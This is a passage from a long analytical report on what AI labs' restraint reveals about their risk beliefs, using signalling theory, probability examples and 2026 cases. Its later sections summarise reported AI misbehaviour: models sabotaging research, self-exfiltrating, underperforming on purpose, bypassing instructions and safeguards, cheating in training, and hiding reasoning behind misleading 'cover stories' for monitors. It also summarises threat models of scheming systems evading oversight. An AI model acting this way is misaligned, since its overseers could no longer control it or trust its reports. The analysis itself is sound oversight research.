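| Too little computing power | Everywhere, or only on some plans | Until capacity grows or costs fall | Continues, perhaps rationed | Keeps holding back | Proceeds soon, perhaps at a lower price |
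| No finished model | Everywhere | Until a model is good enough | None | Hurries, but can't follow at once | Proceeds |

Geography is the clearest test in the table, but the only motive it can identify is compliance with regional laws. A lab that holds back everywhere could have any of the other motives. Duration is less useful, because building a safeguard and installing new chips can both take two months.

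### Where the predictions coincide

A lab's response to a rival's launch may not reveal why it had held back. A lab that was waiting for someone else to go first should follow, but a lab worried about misuse may follow too, because customers can now get the same abilities elsewhere. Several labs have put this reasoning into their safety frameworks. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicated that they considered how much risk their models add beyond competitors' models. If a competitor released a similar model with weaker safeguards, these labs might weaken their own.

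Such a policy makes the test much less useful. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a lab is holding back for business reasons and a 40 percent chance that it is worried about safety. Suppose also that a lab with business reasons follows a rival's launch 80 percent of the time. If a worried lab would follow only 20 percent of the time, seeing the lab follow should raise the observer's estimate that its motive was business from 60 percent to 86 percent. If the worried lab's policy makes it follow 60 percent of the time, the estimate should rise only to 67 percent.

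The safeguards on a rival's launch can help separate the motives. The provisions that GovAI describes apply when a competitor's model is similarly capable and has weaker safeguards. If the rival's safeguards are strong, a worried lab has little reason to relax its own, but a lab that was only waiting for proof of demand now has it. A poorly protected launch is therefore better evidence of a business motive when it follows a well-protected launch than when it follows a reckless one.

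Two labs may also launch within weeks of each other without one following the other. *Social Learning with Intrinsic Preferences* (2024) refers to a problem Manski identified in 1993, the difficulty of telling whether people who behave alike have influenced one another or simply have similar preferences. Labs can also move together because a law changes or a new generation of chips arrives, and an observer who overlooks this will count too many labs as fast followers.

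A lab's behaviour after its stated obstacle has gone should be more revealing, at least when the obstacle was practical. Of the 312 discontinued Chinese drug trials, 90 later restarted. Design problems had stopped 31 percent of the restarted trials, compared with 13 percent of all 312, as one would expect if companies had fixed the designs and carried on. But an AI lab's obstacles can disappear together, as high cost and missing safeguards did before Anthropic launched Fable 5.

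Behaviour across several episodes can still help separate the motives. Suppose each of the three rivals in the four-lab example had previously withheld another model and kept withholding it after a competitor launched something similar. If a lab that follows its safety tests would do this 70 percent of the time, and a lab with other motives 20 percent, the fourth lab should raise its estimate of the probability that each rival follows its tests from 40 percent to 70 percent. The likelihood ratio of each rival's current restraint then rises from 1.29 to 1.74, and the probability of danger rises from 41 percent to 64 percent. This assumes that the labs' motives haven't changed since the earlier episode and that they still have separate reasons for holding back.

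### How afraid a frightened lab is

Even if a pattern of behaviour proves that a lab is afraid of causing harm, it may not show how likely the lab thinks the harm is. Suppose a lab holds back when it could gain 5 but goes ahead when it could gain 15, so its expected loss must be between 5 and 15. This could be Lab A, with its 1 percent risk of losing 1,000, or a Lab C that sees a 20 percent risk of losing 50. Both have an expected loss of 10, so they would change their minds at the same point however often the gain rose or fell.

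A change in the loss can separate them. Suppose a new law imposes a fine of 100 on any lab whose model causes the harm. The fine adds 1 to Lab A's expected loss, which becomes 11, and 20 to Lab C's, which becomes 30. With a gain of 15, Lab A still goes ahead and Lab C now holds back. A lab's reaction to new liability can therefore reveal something about how likely it thinks the harm is, which its reaction to higher demand cannot. Outsiders would need a good estimate of the lab's expected gain to use this test. The lab must also expect to survive to pay the fine, so the test is least useful for the largest catastrophes.

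## Does the cost of restraint show that the concern is real?

A lab that isn't worried about a model may still delay it if the delay is cheap and makes the lab look responsible. It is less likely to do so if the delay is very expensive. Rivals might therefore learn more about a lab's concern from an expensive delay than from a cheap one.

The economist Michael Spence worked out the logic of costly signals in 1973, using the job market as his example. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but they can see how long the applicant studied. If studying is harder for less able people, a demanding enough degree won't be worth the effort for them. Employers can then rely on the degree as a sign of ability, even if it teaches nothing useful for the job.

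Suppose that looking careful is worth 3 to any lab, because it pleases regulators, customers and staff. A worried lab that delays a release also avoids an expected harm worth 5, so the delay is worth 8 to it. If the delay costs less than 3, worried and unworried labs both choose it. If it costs between 3 and 8, only the worried lab does, and if it costs more than 8, neither does.

Suppose that, in the four-lab example, a lab is worried only if its test came out "dangerous". If a delay costs 2, the three rivals would hold back regardless of their test results, so the fourth lab should stay at 25 percent, its estimate from its own "safe" test. If a delay costs 5, their restraint shows that all three of their tests came out "dangerous", and the fourth lab's estimate rises to 90 percent. If a delay costs 10, even worried labs release their models, so a release is no evidence of safety.

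### Four ways to pay

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, sorts signals between states by when the sender pays and whether the cost depends on what it does later. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the same four types to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (October 2023). For a lab, they might look like this:

| Mechanism | When the lab pays | Does its later behaviour matter? | Example |
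|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public promise to pause after a bad test result |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Research time lost in a pause |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Years of extra monitoring |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, it recovers money by keeping its word | A deposit that it forfeits if it releases a model too early |

Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a signal needs to be costly only to a dishonest sender, but finds that peaceful states can seldom show their intentions without cost. A peaceful country that cuts its army, for example, is more exposed to third parties. Even a promise to pause may be costly to an honest lab, because the lab may fall behind rivals with weaker safeguards. This risk was one of Anthropic's reasons for withdrawing its own promise in February 2026. According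 to The Next Web, Anthropic's new policy commits it only to matching competitors' safety efforts. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it made little sense to make "unilateral commitments if competitors are blazing ahead".

It is hard to see what Anthropic lost by breaking its promise. *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (Garfinkle, 2026) described it that June as a $965 billion company. Perhaps its growth hid some loss of trust. But customers have little reason to punish a lab for breaking a promise to pause, since they get a better model sooner. If nobody punishes a lab for breaking such a promise, the promise is weak evidence that the lab's concern is real.

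Sunk costs don't depend on anyone's willingness to punish. OpenAI could not recover the two weeks of reinforcement learning it gave up in August 2026, whatever it did afterwards. CSET's examples of sunk costs include large investments in testing facilities, but these are weaker evidence of worry than lost time because a lab that isn't worried can use the facilities to improve its products.

OpenAI's new monitoring system imposes an installment cost because it needs extra computing power for as long as it runs. Quek distinguishes future costs that a sender can't escape from those it might stop paying. OpenAI could switch the monitoring off, so a rival should give this cost less weight than an equal sum already spent.

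Reducible costs are the least familiar type. One of CSET's examples is investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can follow. A lab pays for the research up front and may recover some of the money if the models are cheaper to check. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses a purer version for states, in which a government places assets in escrow and loses them if it breaks its commitment. A lab could similarly deposit $1 billion and get it back only if it kept a model private until outside testers had approved it.

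Quek tested how people respond to each type. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z left a disputed territory. Each person saw one type of signal at a cost of 0, 2 or 10, on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly, and rated how likely X was to carry out its threat. The average ratings, from 0 to 6, were:

| Type of signal | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
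|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low-cost signal was no more convincing than a free one, except when its costs were reducible. Even the high-cost installment signal was not clearly more convincing than the free one. The result for low-cost signals fits a conjecture by the political scientist James Fearon that a half-hearted signal reveals a lack of resolve, because a determined sender would have accepted a higher cost. By that logic, a lab that delays a model for a week to look careful may be no more convincing than one that only issues a statement.

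The four free signals were essentially the same threat, but their ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. Wording alone therefore changed ratings more than the highest price did for any type except reducible costs. In an earlier experiment, Quek found that players with strong resolve were more likely to pay for a signal, but their opponents were just as likely to give way without it. The opponents thus failed to use the information the payment gave them. A lab could likewise fail to learn from a rival's expensive delay.

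### When the stakes grow or intentions change

Patell and Guest describe two ways costly signals fail between states. They ask how the United States, if it were the only country with very powerful AI, could convince its adversaries that it would not use that AI to threaten their survival.

They call the first difficulty the power shift problem. A sacrifice that looks large today may be trivial compared with what the sender stands to gain later. An aggressive state would gladly make it, wait until it had overwhelming power and then attack. Such a state may even value trust more than a peaceful one does, because it plans to exploit that trust.

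The same can happen to a lab whose reputation becomes more valuable. If it is about to sell shares, or hopes that officials will let it run much stronger systems with little supervision, looking careful might be worth 12 instead of 3. An unworried lab will then accept any delay costing less than 12, so a delay costing 6 no longer proves that a lab is worried. A delay can even be a sign that a lab is unworried. If looking careful is worth 3 to a worried lab but 10 to an unworried one that plans to exploit the trust, only the unworried lab will choose a delay that costs 9.

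A given financial loss also becomes easier to bear as a lab grows. A delay costing $1 billion would have been an enormous sacrifice for Anthropic in 2022, when it had about 50 staff, but by June 2026 that sum was about a thousandth of the company's value.

The second difficulty is that the sender's intentions may change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. A government may get new leaders, or its existing leaders may become more aggressive as they gain power. Labs change too, as the departures from OpenAI's safety teams show.

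A change of intentions matters most to someone relying on a lab's future conduct. A rival that only wants to know whether the lab thinks a current model is dangerous doesn't need the lab's intentions to last. If the lab has just given up a lot to hold the model back, that is evidence of what its leaders believe now, even if their successors would release it. But a rival should check who made each decision before using a sacrifice from 2022 to interpret a decision in 2026.

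### Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude

Anthropic finished training its first chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022. Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 TIME profile, that chief executive Dario Amodei was so worried about the consequences of releasing Claude that he chose to continue internal safety testing instead. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

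*Decoding Intentions* treats Anthropic's delay as a successful costly signal that the company was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to set off elsewhere. The report classes the possible revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost, accepted to promote industry norms rather than to win a larger share of the market later. Under Quek's definitions, this was the kind of installment cost that a sender can stop paying, since Anthropic could have ended the delay at any time.

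The report is less complimentary about OpenAI. According to the report, researchers liked the system card that OpenAI published with GPT-4, which described the model's risks, but the card did less to convince people of OpenAI's commitment to safety because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT to be a low-key research preview and had built it on a model that customers were already using. Competitors nevertheless hurried their own products through safety and ethics reviews or tried to bypass those reviews. Google created a "green lane" to speed up its reviews.

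Comparing a document with a decision is a little unfair, because writing a system card takes work but doesn't mean giving up sales. OpenAI's own delay of GPT-4 would have been a closer parallel, but the report didn't examine what that delay cost.

Helen Toner, one of the paper's co-authors, was a researcher at CSET and also sat on OpenAI's board. Sam Altman objected to the paper. Futurism, citing an email seen by The New York Times, reports that he thought it had put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over a data breach. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. In the quoted complaint, he objected to the damage the paper might do and did not dispute its analysis of the two companies.

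Toner was writing for policymakers who want to judge companies' intentions, so it was reasonable for her to compare the companies. It was also reasonable for a chief executive to dislike a director praising a competitor in print. Altman's email is evidence that he believed a reputation for carelessness could hurt OpenAI with a regulator. If he was right, a careful reputation was already quite valuable to a lab in 2023, and a lab's restraint would show real concern only if the lab gave up more than it gained by looking careful.

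### What the delay cost and what it brought in

Perrigo puts the likely cost to Anthropic in the billions of dollars. In February 2026, Amodei called the decision "very commercially expensive" and said Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI because of it, according to NDTV.

Both estimates rely on what happened later, but how much we can infer from a sacrifice depends on how much the lab expected to lose when it made the choice. In the summer of 2022, nobody knew how successful a chatbot would become. OpenAI's staff were reportedly unimpressed by ChatGPT, and the company almost didn't launch it. If Anthropic saw a 50 percent chance that Claude would earn it $5 billion, it gave up an expected $2.5 billion, but if it saw a 1 percent chance, it gave up only $50 million. Perrigo writes that the staff were in awe of Claude and that Amodei knew it could bring fame and fortune,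 which suggests high expectations. But Perrigo's interviews took place after ChatGPT's success, which may have led people to remember their expectations as higher than they were.

The timing doesn't establish Anthropic's motive either, because a fast follower trying to save money would also have let another company go first and then launched within months. Anthropic had already paid to train Claude, but waiting could still have saved it the cost of serving customers and of finding out whether they wanted a chatbot.

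Anthropic did well afterwards. By 2024 it had raised more than $7 billion and grown to about 500 people. Perrigo found that many in the AI safety community gave Amodei more credit than other executives because he had withheld Claude. In May 2024, Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for keeping advanced AI under human control, left after complaining that management had denied the team promised resources. He then joined Anthropic (Fortune, 2024). Stratechery argues that OpenAI lost a lot of talent to Anthropic, whose safety mission appeals to researchers.

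The 2022 delay alone can explain few of these gains. Leike's complaint was about OpenAI, ChatGPT made investors keen on AI companies in general, and Anthropic's founders had attracted colleagues from OpenAI before Claude existed. To infer Anthropic's motive, a rival would need to know how much of the benefit Amodei expected in 2022. If he expected the reputation to be worth more than the lost sales, Anthropic would have delayed even if it had not been worried about the risks.

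Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described the company's essential bet to Perrigo as "we will show in business that a safer technology makes more money". Amodei said he wanted to change an industry in which the market rewards companies for taking risks and punishes responsible ones. If he succeeded, more labs would behave carefully, but rivals would learn less from a lab's restraint, because even a lab that wasn't worried could choose it for profit.

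Even if the delay was costly and sincere, it was not evidence that Claude was dangerous. Amodei said Anthropic was afraid of starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build later systems safely. After ChatGPT started one, Anthropic felt free to release Claude. Amodei thought the delay had probably gained the world a few months, and he told Perrigo he suspected the decision was right, "but it's not totally clear-cut". A competitor with a similar chatbot could reasonably have inferred that Anthropic thought it risky to go first, but not that it thought chatbots harmful.

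A similar dispute over cost followed Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the podcaster Rob Wiblin for calling the decision costly. Wiblin had noted that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in about three months, and thought Mythos could push it into the hundreds of billions. The post objects that he did not explain this estimate. It also suggests the model might not have been ready and Anthropic might have wanted publicity before selling shares. A commenter replied that calling a business product extremely dangerous is an odd way to market it.

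Wiblin's estimate would overstate the sacrifice even if customers had wanted that much of Mythos, because Anthropic could use its scarce chips to run older models instead. If a set of chips would have earned 10 running Mythos and earned 8 running older models, withholding Mythos cost only 2. In the example at the start of this section, an unworried lab would have paid that much to improve its image.

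### Strong motives other than safety

Giving up a lot shows that a lab had a strong motive, but the motive need not have been safety. Companies that kept products out of the EU gave up sales in a large, rich market because of its laws. Suppose releasing a model would expose any lab to an expected fine of 6. An unworried lab now gains 9 by delaying, 3 from the benefit to its image and 6 from avoiding the fine. It will therefore accept a delay costing 7, which only a worried lab would have chosen without the fine. Having a valuable brand to protect has the same effect.

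Yoder points out that an outsider often can't tell which issue is behind a state's behaviour, and that a state with hostile aims has good reason to link its friendly acts to whatever the other side cares about most. A lab that holds back because of a law can likewise say its reason is safety, and its losses will make the explanation sound convincing.

In early 2026, Anthropic refused, clearly on principle, to let the American military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Next Web reports that the Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it had never before applied to an American company. This suggests that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes accept serious losses for something they believe in. But Anthropic objected to two uses of a model it was already selling, so a rival could not infer from the refusal that Anthropic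 considered the model too dangerous to release.

The cost of a lab's restraint is most informative about its concern when a rival can rule out other reasons for accepting that cost. The lab must have had a finished model and enough capacity to sell it, and no law, official request or threat to its brand that would have been reason enough to wait. It must also have expected the loss when it decided to hold the model back, and the loss must be greater than anything it could hope to gain from looking careful.

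Ruling out only some of the other motives still makes restraint stronger evidence of danger. The earlier calculation for rivals with separate motives gave each of the three a 60 percent chance of holding back whatever its test showed, and the fourth lab put the probability of danger at 41 percent. Suppose that two-thirds of that 60 percent came from weak motives, such as publicity or waiting for someone else to go first, and that the delay now costs too much for those motives to justify it. If a worried lab would still hold back, each rival's chance of holding back whatever its test showed falls to 20 percent. The likelihood ratio of its restraint rises from 1.29 to 2, and the fourth lab's estimate rises to 73 percent. But if the whole 60 percent came from legal obstacles that would justify even the higher cost, the estimate stays at 41 percent.

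Even an inexpensive delay can be evidence of real concern if the lab means to keep it secret. An unworried lab with no other reason to wait would not accept even a small cost, because a secret delay would not make it look careful. But rivals can learn from the delay only once it becomes public, and a lab that expects disclosure may already be counting on credit for its caution.

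## Does the restraint cover internal work or only public release?

A lab can give up a lot of revenue by withholding a model from customers and still run the model across its own systems. Withholding it mainly guards against people who might misuse it, and much less against the model acting on its own, because it could do damage from inside the lab.

### Six places to stop

Each step from training a model to publishing it adds a new danger, so the point at which a lab stops is a clue to what worries it:

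| The furthest the lab goes | Fear that would explain stopping there | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't train the model | The model would be dangerous even in the lab's own hands, or the lab couldn't keep it secure | Anthropic's postponed pretraining |
| Trains it but doesn't use it | The model might do harm once it had access to the lab's systems | The unreleased model from the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI deactivated |
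| Uses it internally | Outsiders would misuse it, even if the lab chose them carefully | Anthropic's Model 2, though the company called this routine |
| Limited release | Strangers would misuse it | Claude Mythos Preview |
| General release with safeguards | People would strip out the safeguards if they had the weights | Fable 5 |
| Publishes the weights | None strong enough to hold anything back | Meta's plan for Muse Spark 1.2 |

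Business reasons, such as a mediocre model or the risk of distillation, can explain most of these choices too.

A halt to training is hard to interpret even if safety is the only motive, because the lab may fear the model itself or may only lack the means to secure it. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text and takes no actions, so a lab that postpones pretraining is probably worried about theft or about handling the finished model. In reinforcement learning, models often act through software tools and may break out of their test environments, so a lab that postpones this stage may also be worried about what the model will do during training.

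The changes a lab makes before it resumes help show whether it feared that it was not yet equipped to train such models or that nobody should train them. OpenAI and Anthropic both used their delays to strengthen safeguards, so they apparently had the first fear. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have since suggested a more basic kind of restraint. They want labs to agree on limits to how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

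A lab can also sell a well-guarded version of a model while running a riskier version itself. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that labs often do their own research with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal system may also have permission to change experimental code or launch training runs, which no customer's chatbot has. The general release therefore shows only that the lab considers the guarded version acceptable.

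### Mythos Preview inside Anthropic

Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company announced in April 2026 that it was withholding the model from the public, largely because of its hacking skills. On the same day, the company published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a separate assessment of the risk from the model's own actions. The update describes heavy internal use for coding, generating data and other tasks, some of it with little human involvement. Anthropic rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

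The assessment covers harm that the model might cause on its own initiative inside the company, such as sabotaging safety research, planting weaknesses in code, corrupting the training data of later models or copying itself to an outside server. Anthropic left out deliberate misuse by people. It also excluded dangers from outside use because so few outsiders had access.

Anthropic separately assessed whether the model would attempt such harm and whether it would succeed. The company checked the training tasks for rewards that might encourage the model to seek power, monitored the training, and studied the model's behaviour in a trial of internal use. It found no sign of hidden goals. A model good enough at keeping secrets could have concealed them, but Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview could not have done so in every test. The company had "moderate confidence" that the model would not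 attempt any of the harms on its list.

Anthropic also expected to catch most serious attempts. Automated monitors reviewed the model's work after the fact, and staff did not rely on Claude for any critical part of their research without human checks. Anthropic thought that deliberately poor work by the model on a high-priority project was unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed to set up an experiment correctly. The company considered the potential for major harm low even if the model copied itself to an outside server.

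Anthropic acknowledged in the assessment that Mythos Preview sometimes got around an obstacle by ignoring instructions. The model was dishonest about doing so, or made its actions harder to notice, in fewer than one in 500,000 responses. Anthropic ran its most autonomous internal work either in isolated environments or behind filters that block dangerous actions, and thought the model could probably get past at least one of the two. The company had also found errors in its training, monitoring, testing and security. It did not consider them a significant risk with this model, but wrote that the same standard would be insufficient for more capable ones.

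Anthropic therefore seems to have feared what hackers would do with Mythos Preview more than what the model would do by itself. A rival would have been wrong to take the limited release as a sign that Anthropic was afraid of losing control of the model.

A lab's choice to withhold a model from customers but use it internally doesn't prove which it thinks is more dangerous, because the lab gains different amounts from selling the model and from using it. Suppose a lab expects to lose 5 units of value from misuse by customers and 8 from accidents in its own use. If it would gain 3 units from sales and 10 from internal use, it will withhold the model from customers and keep using it, although it expects more harm from its own use.

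The same problem limits what a rival can infer. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a lab fears losing control of a model. A lab with that fear is 1.5 times as likely to withhold the model from customers as a lab without it, so withholding it raises the rival's estimate to 60 percent. The rival then learns that the lab uses the model heavily internally. If a lab with the fear would do so 20 percent of the time and a lab without it 80 percent, the estimate falls to 27 percent. But if internal use is so valuable that a lab with the fear would do it 60 percent of the time, the estimate falls only to 53 percent.

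A rival could learn more from Anthropic's reasons but could not simply adopt its conclusion. Anthropic wrote that the risk would also be very low across the industry if every developer had similar models and practices. A lab with poorer monitoring or a model that is better at keeping secrets doesn't meet that condition. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-behaved model so far but still rated it riskier than earlier ones because it was more capable. It expected a much more capable model with the same tendencies to probably be riskier still.

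### Proofs from models that nobody can buy

Labs sometimes publish results from unreleased models. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites both as public evidence of how powerful the withheld models are.

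These results are some evidence that the labs have better models than the ones they sell, although a research model may be too expensive or unreliable to be a product. They also show that the labs were willing to use the models on very hard problems.

Published proofs are weaker evidence that the labs trust the models. Mathematicians can check a proof step by step, so a lab can publish one without trusting the model that found it. Checking everything a model does when it writes code for the lab's own systems is much harder. A lab that let a model do mathematics in isolation but kept it away from its infrastructure could be quite frightened of it. Publishing a proof also brings publicity without giving strangers access to the model, so even a lab worried only about misuse would have good reason to do it.

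### Doubts among staff in November 2026

Mills's 24 November Axios article was mainly about fear inside the two labs. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that unreleased models were becoming so powerful that many employees no longer believed the labs could release them safely. They said the models were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

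They gave two main reasons. First, more capable models are better at finding ways to cheat in reinforcement learning, including by getting around safety measures. Second, researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad intentions, but according to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. This directly affects Anthropic's April argument, which depended partly on Mythos Preview being bad at keeping secrets.

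One option under debate was for labs to stop releasing new frontier models and use them only internally. The labs could still sell products for business, science and mathematics. Some people wanted labs to stop training new models as well, while others thought the control problems were fixable.

Restricting only public release doesn't fit the employees' fears very well. It would remove most of the danger if they were worried mainly about criminals, but the problems they described arise while the lab is training and testing a model, before any customer has used it. The Hugging Face breach also began with models that OpenAI was testing internally.

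An Anthropic spokesperson made much the same point to Mills, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models as well as what it released. It also said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and mentioned that it had postponed pretraining.

OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, while Anthropic's reply also covered training and internal use. But OpenAI's pauses earlier in the year had covered training and some internal work, so that one sentence is not enough to conclude that OpenAI cared only about customers.

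Keeping a model internal somewhat reduces the risk of losing control, because the lab can monitor every copy and switch them all off. In its April assessment, Anthropic thought bad behaviour was unlikely to spread between AI agents on the open internet in Mythos Preview's case, partly because few people had access to the model. The protection is weakest against sabotage of the lab's own research, because a model has to be working inside the lab to do that.

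A rival should take the staff's doubts seriously but not treat them as the labs' official judgment. The sources had reason to know what the models could do, and some accused executives of being out of touch with the danger. But worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so a rival can't infer from more than two dozen sources what share of the staff agrees with them. If executives disagree with their researchers, a lab's decisions may reveal only what the executives believe.

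### Why outsiders see internal use least

When a lab releases a model, users report problems, researchers study it and competitors test it. Kwon and Casper note that internal use produces none of these signals, so outsiders learn about it only when the lab tells them. A rival that sees no release often can't tell whether a lab has shut a model down or given it access to the whole company.

That gap is serious because some of the most worrying ways of losing control of AI begin with internal use. In the Apollo Research report *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to be used inside labs first, and some never to be used anywhere else.

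Their main concern is a scheming system, one that secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. If a lab unknowingly uses such a system to automate AI research, the system has a legitimate reason to use large amounts of computing power and work on the lab's code, so it can gather more resources while appearing to do its job. If the lab also uses it for safety research, the system may help design the tests meant to expose it. A customer's chatbot has far fewer such opportunities.

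Stix and colleagues also argue that labs may limit external releases to gain a competitive advantage. AI researchers are a lab's scarcest and most valuable workers, so a lab that automates their work can extend its lead, then use its better models to extend it further. Keeping those models internal also hides its progress from competitors. A lab that stops releasing its best models may therefore be racing harder than before, and rivals could mistake this for caution.

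Some laws now require labs to tell regulators about internal use, but the information rarely reaches rivals. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. According to the California State Assembly, the summaries are confidential, and lawmakers removed a requirement to publish the assessments while considering the bill. A rival can read only the lab's published safety framework, which must explain how the lab assesses the risk of internal use but need not give the results.

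Regulators don't see everything either. Kwon and Casper point out that California receives summaries instead of the underlying test data and cannot independently check them. The state's SB 53 also requires a lab to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but doesn't define that word. New York's RAISE Act has the same two gaps. EU rules require labs to give regulators a detailed report on a model only when they put it on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators mostly get the lab's general framework and reports of serious incidents. Illinois has also passed a transparency and incident-reporting law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

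Incident reports could reveal more, since SB 53 requires them to state whether internal use was involved. But Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Lawmakers had earlier narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm. From 2027 the state must publish a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, but the figures will be anonymised and combined, so rivals will not be able to tell which lab had which problem. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

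In November 2026, California officials recommended independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Such testing would cover internal models too, but this is only a proposal. Rival labs would benefit directly only if the state published the results or shared them with other labs.

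### A lab that never planned to release anything soon

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and a month later founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company's only goal and only planned product is a safe superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people). According to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), the founders wanted to advance safety and capability together without chasing frequent product updates, an approach they called "scale in peace". SSI published no research for the next two years, and for most of that time its website had little more than a short mission statement and a recruitment page.

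SSI was trying to build a more powerful system than any on sale, though an observer who looked only at releases would have thought it the most restrained lab in the industry. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported that in July 2026 SSI made a deal with the chipmaker Nvidia that would increase its computing power about tenfold. Sutskever said the company had "research that is worthy of scaling up".

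SSI also gave up less by staying silent than OpenAI or Anthropic would by delaying a release. It had no customers and had still raised more than $7 billion, at a valuation of $32 billion. Nvidia invested after getting a rare look at SSI's secret research, so SSI could convince investors without showing anything to the public.

SSI would have released nothing in its first two years whatever its tests showed, so a lab that counts its rivals' restraint as evidence of danger should leave SSI out. The founders' plan suggests that they thought commercial pressure was bad for safety, but they made that judgment about how a lab should work before they had built anything, so it isn't evidence about any particular model.

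The investor Gavin Baker said that SSI planned to release its first model in August 2026, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that the company might be close to unveiling a product. A release would not mean that SSI had become less afraid, because it was never known to be holding back a finished model out of fear.

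## Can statements and outside inspection replace the guesswork?

Manski advised researchers who wanted to know what people believe to ask them. A lab could likewise ask its rivals. In the five-lab example at the start, the fifth lab could have learned from the other four's private estimates whether release was a close call or a bad mistake. In 2026 the labs' leaders wrote at length about their fears, and Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators in. A rival can learn a good deal from this, but it still can't get the labs' private estimates.

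### What the signatures on a letter reveal

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of the leading labs published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over much of the work of building their successors. The copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shows that 1,134 people had signed that day, 267 of them anonymously. A day later the total had passed 1,200, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed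 the letter as companies.

The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so people with very different fears could sign. Preparing an option requires little sacrifice, and someone who sees a 1 percent chance of disaster may want it as much as someone who sees a 50 percent chance. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* collects comments that show this range. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. His colleague Leo Gao wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's models breaking out of their test environments or future AI wiping out humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous and approved of that choice.

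He also relays a rough count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which 9.8 percent of employees signed at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and its AI lab, DeepMind. Anthropic's chief executive had signed, which makes signing easier for everyone below him, and the company attracts people who care about safety, so the gap doesn't show that Anthropic is three times as worried as OpenAI. Employees also don't always share the views of the people who make a company's decisions. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Mark Zuckerberg said that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

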